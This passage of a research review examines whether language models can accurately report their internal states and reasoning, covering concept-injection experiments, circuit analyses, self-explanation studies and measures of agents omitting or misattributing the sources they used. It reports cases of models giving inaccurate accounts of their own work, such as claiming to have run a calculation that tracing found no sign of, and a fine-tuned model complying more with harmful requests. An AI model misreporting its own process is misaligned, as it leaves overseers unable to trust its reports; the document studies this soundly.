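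Two controls count against a general push towards "yes" in the main model. With the accurate description, answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points across 16 combinations of prompt and document, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. But answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

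The model's activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had planted. The researchers asked the model to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, so a tendency to say "love" could not produce the right digit. With the document about introspection, the choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The results varied widely by concept. The model picked "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that was the right answer, but also on 43% of all trials, and it almost never identified "bread". The researchers read these choices at layer 62, before the final layers weakened the signal, so the results do not show what the model would have answered.

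In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the concept with a pattern from a version of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Answers about injection moved by 2 points on average, while answers to unrelated questions without a clear answer moved by 17. The researchers do not count this as detection. The model's success with words like "truth" may therefore not extend to the changes a safety team would most want it to report.

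### The circuit in Gemma-3-27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traces how a detection report arises. They injected 500 concepts, one at a time, into layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers. The model detected 38% of the injections on average, but the rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts and zero for 63. It did well with garlic and thunderstorms and failed with irony and silk, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns. After an injection of "irony", Gemma said it detected nothing and added that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

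The model raised no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10. Some other trial numbers triggered false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. A false-alarm rate of zero under one prompt therefore may not hold under another.

To find the components responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect. Replacing the part of layer 45 that processes each position separately had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39% to 24%. They then used transcoders, which are separate models trained to approximate such components and break their computation down into features.

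One group of features, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" and is typically most active when there is no injection. When the researchers reset the gates in injected runs to their normal level, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection on up to 25% of trials. The features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no such effect. So this model reports an injection mainly because its default denial has been switched off.

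Features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers, do the switching off. Each one responds to a change in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. A simplified gate *g* with two carriers shows why the circuit needs both stages:

$$g = \max\big(0,\; 10 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)\big)$$

Here *x* is how far the injection moves the activations along one direction. With no injection, the gate is at its full value of 10. If *x* is 8 or −8, one of the carriers responds and the gate falls to 2. The gate therefore responds to a large change in either direction, while no single carrier responds to both.

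Gemma has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some relate to the planted concept, such as geological terms for granite, while others are active on interjections. When the researchers reset the carriers for the leading gate, its activity roughly doubled, which confirms that carriers normally suppress it. But no small set of carriers was essential.

Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a change, the model named the right concept 58% of the time. After they reset the gates, it did so 46% of the time. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detecting a change and naming it depend on partly separate processes.

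*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division of labour, but in attention heads. When the model had to locate an injection among ten tokens, 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether it reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position. Redirecting those later heads to another token usually made the model name that token's position. The difference from Gemma-3-27B is probably due to the task. Here, the vector is present at only one earlier token, and only attention heads can carry information from there to the answer. In Lindsey's design, the vector is also present where the model writes its answer.

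### What post-training changes

Before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, Gemma claimed a detection on about 40% of injected trials and 42% of control trials, so its *d′* was about zero. A stricter threshold would have lowered both rates together. But the finished assistant raised no false alarms and still detected many injections, so post-training must have changed more than its willingness to say "yes". The leading gate's characteristic response to injections was also much weaker in the base model.

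Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage that produces the detection ability in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model had many false alarms. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. When the researchers ran this training themselves with 5,000 pairs, the detection rate rose to 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they randomly shuffled which answer counted as better, the difference was about zero. Pairs about mathematics or code also worked, although they don't concern introspection, and nobody has explained why. The same method gave Gemma's base model a difference of at most 5 points, compared with 38 for the official assistant, so other parts of the assistant's training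 must matter too.

Post-training can also suppress reports. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes the model refuse harmful requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a *d′* of 1.8. We can't tell from the published rates whether sensitivity improved or only the threshold moved, because the original *d′* depends on how close to zero the true false-alarm rate was. If it was 0.1%, *d′* was already about 1.9 and only the threshold moved, but if it was 0.5%, *d′* was 1.3 and sensitivity improved as well.

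In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned five finished assistants on pairs that favoured affirming internal states over denying them. Detection generally improved while false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional instead caused many false alarms. An assistant's denial that it has internal states may therefore partly reflect a learned habit that also blocks some accurate reports.

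### What the learned vector adds

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that they added to the model's activations on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts so that the model would report and name the planted concept on injected trials and deny an injection on control trials. On 100 other concepts, the best such vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. It raised the share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept by 54.7 points, and the model still produced no false alarms.

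The added vector was the same on injected and control trials, so the information distinguishing them had to come from the rest of the network. A hit rate of at least 75% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean a *d′* of 3.2 or more, well above the 1.7 for Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively. If so, the unmodified network already separated injected from control trials much better than its answers suggested.

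### Why the circuit fits two readings

On a first-order reading, the carriers respond to unusual content, as they might if the text were strange, and the gates produce "No" when nothing is unusual. This does not require the model to represent its own state. Many gate features are also active around negative answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that at least the last step is not specific to introspection.

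On a second-order reading, the carriers compare the network's current state with the state that the context would normally produce. The gates then combine these comparisons into information about the network's own processing. Singh and colleagues credit the study with important first steps, but point out that its design can't distinguish the two readings, because every intervention changes how strongly a signal reaches the answer and both readings predict the same results.

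A more informative experiment would measure the carriers and gates while the model reads strange text without an injection, such as the manipulated prompts that Singh and colleagues used. If the same features responded in the same way, the first-order reading would be better. If some responded only when the activations didn't fit the text, the circuit would contain information about the network's state that strange input alone couldn't supply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that even if the model couldn't distinguish the two cases, it might be confused about the source of a signal rather than lack access to it. They describe their findings as first-order and say that none requires second-order monitoring.

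### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5% on 121 concepts that were not in the training set, while two of the smaller models reached only 43% and 50%. The trained Qwen model also named 71.2% of the concepts correctly and raised no false alarms.

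They had predicted that training would work by treating an injection as a shift in normally distributed activations. If *v* is the planted vector, α its strength and Σ the normal variation in the activations, the best possible detector has the sensitivity

$$d' = \alpha\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

Sensitivity therefore grows in proportion to the strength, but the hit rate can rise sharply. If *d′* equals the strength α and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.5%, the hit rate is 6% at a strength of 1, 28% at 2 and 92% at 4. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose even more sharply, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 94% at 2. The formula also implies that a vector of a given length is harder to detect if activations normally vary a lot along its direction.

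Singh and colleagues object to using trained models as evidence, because fine-tuning may create a new mechanism for the task and reveal nothing about an existing ability. Results from Fonseca Rivera and Africa support this objection. They made vectors for the same purpose by other methods and scaled them to equal size. The trained model detected 64% to 96% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of those that did not. A general ability to notice altered activations should not depend so strongly on how researchers calculated the vector. The model also did not detect 94% of random vectors, but its training had included random vectors as negative examples.

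Fonseca Rivera and Africa reply that fine-tuning redirects something the model already does. In the trained Gemma model, successive layers turned different injected vectors towards a shared direction. A formula predicted the end result, and adding that result directly to the last layer produced the same probability of a detection report as a normal injection. A similar formula predicted how injections pass through the untrained model, though the result pointed in a direction that did not trigger the trained model's report. This shows that the trained detector builds on existing processing, but any network has to pass a change on to later layers, and the link from that change to a report seems to be new. The single vector that Macar and colleagues trained is better evidence of an existing ability, because it has only about 5,000 numbers, which leaves little room to add a new one.

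Detecting an injected vector also did not protect the trained models from its influence. When researchers injected vectors that pushed towards wrong answers, the five models tested gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training. Without any injection, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report does not feed back into the processing that produces the answer.

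### When the prompt pulls on the report

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, tested whether misleading examples can draw a report away from the intervention it should describe. The experimenters injected directions for joy, anger, fear or calm into three small open models and recorded their answers. They then asked each model, without an injection, what it would answer under a named intervention, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers given under a different intervention, such as anger.

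The experimenters measured how many content words each report shared with the real answers under the two interventions, on a scale where zero means equal overlap. Without examples, the reports were slightly closer to the correct answers, with scores from −0.012 to −0.025. Four misleading examples moved the reports towards the wrong answers, with scores from 0.030 to 0.114. Both effects were small compared with the score for reproducing the correct answers exactly, which would have been between −0.75 and −0.96. When the model first had to identify correctly which intervention the examples came from, the shift towards the wrong answers largely disappeared.

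The reporting model had no injection, so it had no planted state to read. The experiment shows that examples can bias a model's predictions about itself, but not that they can override a signal in its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa came closer to testing for such an override. They planted one concept in their trained Gemma model while the text at the start of the prompt suggested another. The model still named the planted concept on 70% of trials, compared with 89% when the prompt only asked about the wrong concept.

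## Descriptions and predictions of the model's own computation

An experimenter who plants a concept in a model knows what the model should report, but the model didn't produce that concept itself. The invoice agent's "carried the one" is a claim about the model's own work. To check such a claim, researchers have to find out how the model adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for one sum, comparing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it says it adds them.

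### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers broke the model's computation down into features and traced which features drove which others. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

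The last-digit path works like a memorised table, and the model also uses it in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

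In one conversation, the model answered "95" in a single word, and the user asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as when the model was given the sum alone.

The model's description is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 separately to get the final 5. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying, since the size of the sum came from a rough estimate of the two full numbers. The tracing could have missed something, because even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, as Anthropic acknowledges.

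Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, which describe carrying. It learns to add from text such as "36 + 59 = 95", which doesn't show the method, so training strengthens whatever internal process makes the right number more likely. Neither kind of learning involves comparing the explanation with the process. A network that did carry would have learned the same explanation from the same text, so its explanation would be accurate but not grounded.

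In the same research, some of Claude's written reasoning matched its processing. When Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. A reader would have had little reason to trust one answer more than the other.

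### Reporting decision weights learned in training

With addition, human text suggests an explanation that happens to be wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created a case in which it suggests nothing either way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each facing one type of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

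$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here *w* is an attribute's weight and *o* with the subscript *i* is the option's normalised value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, leaving aside the other three attributes. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32, or 40. One with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4, or 44, so Macbeth chooses the second condo, which is smaller and has lower ceilings.

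The researchers trained the models on 50 choices for each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the models' weights. The estimates correlated .84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. These conversations included none of the model's earlier choices, so it couldn't infer its weights from them.

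The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices.

| What the researchers tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights, reported by the original model without fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native weights, before training on correct reports | .46 | .40 |
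| Native weights, after training on correct reports | .71 | .70 |

The original models play the same role as Nisbett and Bellows's observers. They had only general knowledge, and their answers were almost uncorrelated with the weights the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models' reports must therefore contain something those models learned from the choices. The reports are still far from exact. A correlation of .54 means they account for 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of .74 means they account for 55%. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about .80.

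For the further training, the researchers gave the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The improvement also carried over to native weights, the ones a model uses for new characters whose preferences nobody has trained into it. This result matters most to a supervisor, because an ordinary agent's preferences aren't deliberately installed random numbers. But it is weaker evidence of access than the result on the other half of the characters, because a model's untrained idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would choose probably follows common sense, and its report might too. One could test how much of the .70 requires any access to the model by having a different model guess the same weights.

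Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices might instead have taught the models to make matching statements without examining how they decide. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions so that particular, randomly chosen words would appear first or second in its replies. The model also learned to answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in its training. The paper presents this as an explanation of how models come to introspect, but it also explains how a model could predict itself correctly without introspecting. Training had tied each question to a word, and the model could use that link both to reply and to predict its reply.

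If the model's choices and reports are linked only because the same training shaped both, later training could change the choices without changing the reports. Researchers could test this by disabling the part of the network that applies Macbeth's weight for ceilings and checking whether the reported weight also changes.

### Models trained to explain their own features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* concerns the processing inside the network, whereas decision weights describe a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models to give explanations in words, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The models learned to describe what information a feature encodes, how internal activations affect one another, and how particular input tokens influence the output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, they could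 also explain some new cases. A model trained to explain its own computations generally explained them better than a different model trained to do so, even when the other model was much more capable.

Singh and colleagues regard this advantage, which looks like privileged access, as simply a consequence of the architecture. Every layer of a network learns to use the activations that earlier layers produce, so a model already works with its own internal format, while a different model first has to learn it. Similarly, people can usually read their own shorthand faster than a colleague can, which isn't considered introspection.

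Translating the activations into the other model's format before asking it to explain them would make the comparison fairer. If the advantage then disappeared, the objection would be right. Either way, a trained explanation of which tokens influenced an output is close to what the invoice agent's supervisor wants to know about the error message.

The larger risk is that a model trained this way learns to reproduce any errors in the training answers, which come from an interpretability method. If researchers had labelled Claude's "fake" and "fraud" feature as "technical exposition", a model trained on that label would have given the wrong explanation fluently, and its answer would have counted as correct on a test based on the same labels.

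### Predicting one's own behaviour

Predictions are easier to check than explanations, because an experimenter only needs to compare them with what the model does. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, and Binder and colleagues concluded that the first models had privileged access.

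They acknowledged that the model could be simulating itself. It could compute the reply as usual and then pick out the second character, which requires no information about how it produces replies. Song and colleagues also object that models with different training data will have different habits, so a model's answers may match its own habits best only because no other model is as similar to it.

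Their grammar study controlled for this by including near-copies of the same model. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, they scored each model's direct and stated preferences as

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{meta}} = \log P(\text{"1"}) - \log P(\text{"2"})$$

For the second measure, Song and colleagues presented the sentences in both orders and averaged the results. They then correlated each model's answers with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. If a model's answers correlate, for example, .30 with its own preferences and .15 with those of an unrelated model, it could have privileged access. But if its answers also correlate .30 with the preferences of a near-copy trained from a different random start, the model has no special knowledge of itself. They found this second pattern. A second experiment, on which of two words better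 continues a text, also showed no sign of special access.

The models judged grammar well by both measures, so they had understood the questions. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when judged by their probabilities, while smaller ones were less accurate when asked. This suggests that the answers draw on different knowledge than the probabilities do, perhaps including what people have written about grammar. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so a model can answer it correctly without using its own probabilities, much as people in Evans's example answer a question about their beliefs by looking at the world. The study is good evidence that such answers don't reveal a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence that a model couldn't report them if asked which sentence it would be more likely to write.

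Naphade and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using more recent models without fine-tuning. One task was to predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply the model was about to give. The models in the main comparison were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across all the tasks, models usually predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = .02). But the models compared were as different as Grok, Llama and GPT-4o, so Song and colleagues' objection applies. Another task was to identify which of five similar questions had led to a given reply, and any careful reader could attempt that.

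Their most striking result concerns ethical dilemmas. They recorded how often GPT-5.2 chose each option after reasoning at length, and then asked it to predict this without reasoning. They also recorded its immediate answer to the dilemma. To measure how far a distribution *q* is from the distribution *p* that the model reached by reasoning, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

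On average, the model's prediction matched its choices after reasoning much more closely than its immediate answer did. Naphade and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour, but a prediction can also have a lower divergence just because it is less confident. If the model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, and its immediate answer is A with 99% probability, the divergence is 0.78. A prediction of 50% for each option has a divergence of only 0.08, even though it contains no information about the model. Asking for a prediction may only make the model less confident.

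The researchers also examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When asked for a prediction, it spread its attention weights in one late layer over more of the prompt than when it answered immediately. Copying these weights into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 24% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers suggest that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction changes how the model analyzes the dilemma, which is not the same as the model being able to predict what it will decide.

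In some cases, a model holds information about its future output. Anthropic found that Claude represented possible final words, such as "rabbit", before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they injected "green", it ended in "green". The same method could test whether a model predicts its output by using its current plan or only by predicting what a similar model would write. An experimenter could inject "green" and ask the model to predict its last word before it writes the line. If the model predicted "green", it would be using its altered plan, which an unaltered copy would not have.

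### Using self-knowledge without describing it

Christopher Ackerman's tests of metacognition, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use models' behavior instead of their verbal reports. He followed research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can act on it. For instance, a model that may either answer a question or pass it to a teammate should answer the questions it would get right. Ackerman found increasing evidence that models released since early 2024 can use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers, though these abilities were coarse and depended on the context.

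This approach removes one source of confabulation, since a model can't succeed just by repeating how people talk about their minds. But a model could still succeed without introspective access. Some questions look difficult to anyone, so a model could pass them on after judging only the text. Even a model that relies on its own confidence may need only the strength of its evidence for an answer, as in the first-order model of confidence.

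### Labels computed from the model's activations

Biofeedback shows people a live measurement of their body, such as their heart rate, so that they can learn to control it. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They started with short first-person statements, some of which described something unethical. One said "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another had "hated" in place of "loved". They trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of statement using the model's activations. The classifier defines a direction *w*, and each statement *x* gets a score from the activations *h* it produces:

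$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Ji-An and colleagues sorted the scores, which measured the model's activations along one direction, into two groups and labelled each group. The model then read a series of statements with their labels and predicted the label of a new one. In another version, the direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most and doesn't use ethical judgements. The models predicted the labels well above chance, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

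Singh and colleagues point out that the labels in the first version nearly coincide with "ethical" and "unethical", so a model could notice that pattern in the examples and classify the new statement by its meaning. To rule this out, they randomly shuffled the ethical judgements before training the classifier. The classifier still gave a direction in the model's activations, but its labels no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

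For the version with principal components, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers whose only input was the average of a statement's input token vectors, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the language models did.

The shuffled version is a very hard test, even for a system with perfect access to its activations. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a vast number of directions fit a few hundred labelled examples. The model would have to infer which arbitrary direction the experimenters chose and also read where its activations fall along that direction. The model's failure therefore removes the evidence for monitoring but is only weak evidence against it. A fairer test would use a direction that the model relies on but that is hard to infer from the text.

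Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to test whether models can monitor conflicts between beliefs. A model might know that the capital of France is Paris and then read a passage that names Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was represented across the layers, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input vectors for "France" and "Rome" alone, without the question or the passage. When predicting the strength of the original belief, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and the classifier 50%, while always choosing the most common group would have scored 42%. When predicting the strength of the false answer, the model scored 54%, below the 57% it would have scored by always choosing the most common group.

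The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 450 examples, while the model's prompt contained 30. It still shows that the names alone provide much of the information needed for the task, perhaps because models know more about frequently mentioned places and people. The model's own scores were also very close to those of the simplest guess, which leaves little success to explain.

### Rating a state throughout a conversation

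Martorell and Bianchi studied states that arise during ordinary conversation in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 40 ten-turn conversations with Llama-3.2-3B on everyday topics such as planning meals. At every turn, the researchers asked Llama to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so Llama never saw its earlier ratings.

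To measure the corresponding internal state, they generated replies under two opposite instructions for each of the four concepts, such as to be sad and to be happy, and took the difference between the average activations as that concept's direction. Before adding the question about the rating, they measured how far the model's latest reply lay along that direction.

The number the model would print was nearly useless. It often gave the same rating turn after turn, using on average only one to four of the ten possible values. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities behind it:

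$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its expected rating is 7.4. If the probabilities shift to 55% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 7.45, but the model would still print "7" if it always picks the most likely token.

These expected ratings correlated with the internal measurements. The rank correlation was .76 for interest, .68 for wellbeing, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus, compared with −.11 to .17 for random directions. A shared drift over the conversation can't fully explain this, because the ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity already correlated with the measurements at the first turn. When the researchers shifted the activations along one of the four directions, the matching rating changed as expected.

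The results for focus show why both kinds of evidence are necessary. Shifting the activations over the full range changed the focus rating by about 3.2 points, more than for any other concept, yet this rating followed the model's natural variation least closely. A report can therefore depend causally on a state and still be a poor guide to it, for instance because natural changes in the state are small compared with other influences on the answer.

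Results also varied with the size of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations for wellbeing and interest reached .93 and .96. The correlation was close to zero for impulsivity and −.23 for focus, so higher focus ratings went with slightly lower measurements. Martorell and Bianchi report that average performance improves with size, but this average leaves out two cases in which shifting the activations moved the rating the wrong way. They had reason to suspect that the measured directions were poor in those cases, but the models may also have reported the states wrongly. If so, the average excludes some failures it should count.

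Random directions control for chance, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model infers its rating from the text. A cheerful reply is likely to score high on the direction for happiness, and a model that rereads the reply could give a high rating because the words sound cheerful, as any other reader might. Having another model rate the same transcript would provide the comparison that Singh and colleagues recommend. The shifts in activations are better evidence of grounding, but they raise the same question as Lindsey's "love" example, since a vector for happiness may make the model rate anything as happier. Asking the model to rate the user's happiness under the same shift would help distinguish a grounded self-report from this general bias.

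Even a perfect focus rating would not show whether the invoice agent focused on the error message. The direction comes from the difference between distracted and focused replies, so it measures a general manner of responding, not which part of the input took priority.

### Why weights were easier to report than addition

Researchers asked both Plunkett's models and Claude how they had reached an answer, but only Plunkett's models gave a substantially correct account. Access to the process could explain the difference, but so could the text the models learned from. People who say they dislike high ceilings tend to choose low ones, and they write about both. A model trained on such text learns that the stated preference and the choices go together, so fine-tuning it on choices can also change what it says about its preferences. No comparable text connects Claude's method of addition, which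 combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, to a description of that method, because people who explain how they added two numbers to get 95 write about carrying instead.

This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by training a model to choose by a rule that people never describe, such as weighing ceiling height only when the floor area is an odd number. If the model followed the rule but still reported a simple preference, its accuracy about ordinary preference weights would come more from familiar ways of talking than from access to its own computation. Training on correct explanations might then connect the model's reports to its computation, but only for processes that researchers can already identify by other means.

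## Agents' accounts of what they relied on and did

A supervisor usually has narrower questions than whether a model introspects, such as whether an error message led to a particular fix or whether the agent ran the test before it called the work finished. The supervisor can answer both without reading the network's activations. Rerunning the agent without the error message can show whether the message led to the fix, and the action log can show whether and when the test ran.

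### Removing or altering a source

Suppose the invoice agent says it relied on the error message. If the agent changes line 12 in 90% of runs with the message and 20% without it, the message had a large influence and the statement is true. If the rates are 90% and 88%, the agent would nearly always have made the same change anyway.

Researchers can test what information an agent took from the message by changing the expected total in it. The agent's fix will change if it copies the total into the code, but not if it only learned from the message that something was wrong.

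Removing one source at a time can miss the message's influence if the test file contains the same total. Removing random combinations of sources solves this. Suppose the agent makes the right fix whenever it has at least one of the two, and each is present in half of the runs. The agent always succeeds when it has the message, but otherwise succeeds only in the half of the runs that include the test file. The message therefore raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average, and so does the file.

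### Attention weights as a shortcut

Each removal requires another run, so testing an agent that has read hundreds of documents takes a lot of computation. Attention weights require no extra computation because the model already produces them. They measure influence imperfectly, since a token can get a high weight and contribute little to the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examined whether the weights can still predict the effects of removal.

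In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, read a report on an American football game and answered a question about kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high attention weights to the distances of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. The attention weight averaged over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Earlier work had found that such averages predict influence well for some models and very badly for others.

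Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore gave each head its own coefficient θ. The score of a source *s* is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where *A* is the attention weight that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, they removed random halves of the input and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the same answer. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes.

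In an invented case with two attention heads, the first gives the error message a weight of 0.6 and the list of invoices 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The list has the higher average weight, 0.40 against 0.35. But if only the first head's weights predict the effects of removal, the heads' coefficients will be close to 1 and 0, and the message will score about 0.6 against about 0.1 for the list.

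Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs per model. After that, the method scored a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, and it was about as accurate as removing sources dozens of times for that answer. It also worked well when the training examples came from a different task. So attention weights contain information about influence, but researchers had to remove sources to find out which heads to trust. A picture of one head's weights, or of an average, doesn't establish that an agent relied on something.

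### Omissions and false attributions

Once researchers have measured influence, they can compare it with what the model says. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this for short factual questions. Each prompt included a piece of information that pointed to a known answer, such as a guess by the user. The model answered once with the guess and four times without it. If *c* is the number of those four answers that match the guess, then

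$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model gives the guessed answer and } c \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if it gives another answer, or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a user guesses that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model says "Sydney" with the guess and "Canberra" four times without it, the guess influenced the answer. If the user guesses Canberra, the model's answer agrees with the guess but doesn't depend on it. The definition leaves out some kinds of influence. For example, it wouldn't count a wrong guess that prompted the model to check its memory and correct its own mistake.

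Four answers are also a small sample. If a model gives a certain answer 40% of the time whatever the user says, the rule will label the guess influential in about 19% of cases. This doesn't seem to have been a large problem in practice, since annotators who reviewed 100 errors by a trained model questioned only 8 of the influence labels.

The prompt asked the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". An omission is a failure to name an influential source. A false attribution is naming a source that had no influence. The omission rate is the share of influential sources that the model omits, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential sources that it names. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

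$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \text{omission rate}) + (1 - \text{false-attribution rate})\big]$$

A hypothetical agent reads 100 sources, 30 of which influence its answers. It names 12 of those 30 as influences, along with 7 of the 70 that had no influence. It therefore omits 60% of the influential sources and falsely credits 10% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 65%, the average of the 40% of influential sources and the 90% of other sources that it classifies correctly. Its raw accuracy is 75%, because it classifies 12 + 63 of the 100 sources correctly. An agent that never named any source would have a raw accuracy of 70% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

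In the same data, 12 of the 19 sources this agent named were influential (63%), compared with 18 of the 81 it left out (22%). A supervisor could therefore use the agent's mention of a source as evidence that the source was influential, but the lack of a mention is a poor reason to conclude that a source had no effect.

### How frontier models did

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, about half trivia and half based on common misconceptions. These are the results for seven of the models.

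| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 1% | 0.53 |
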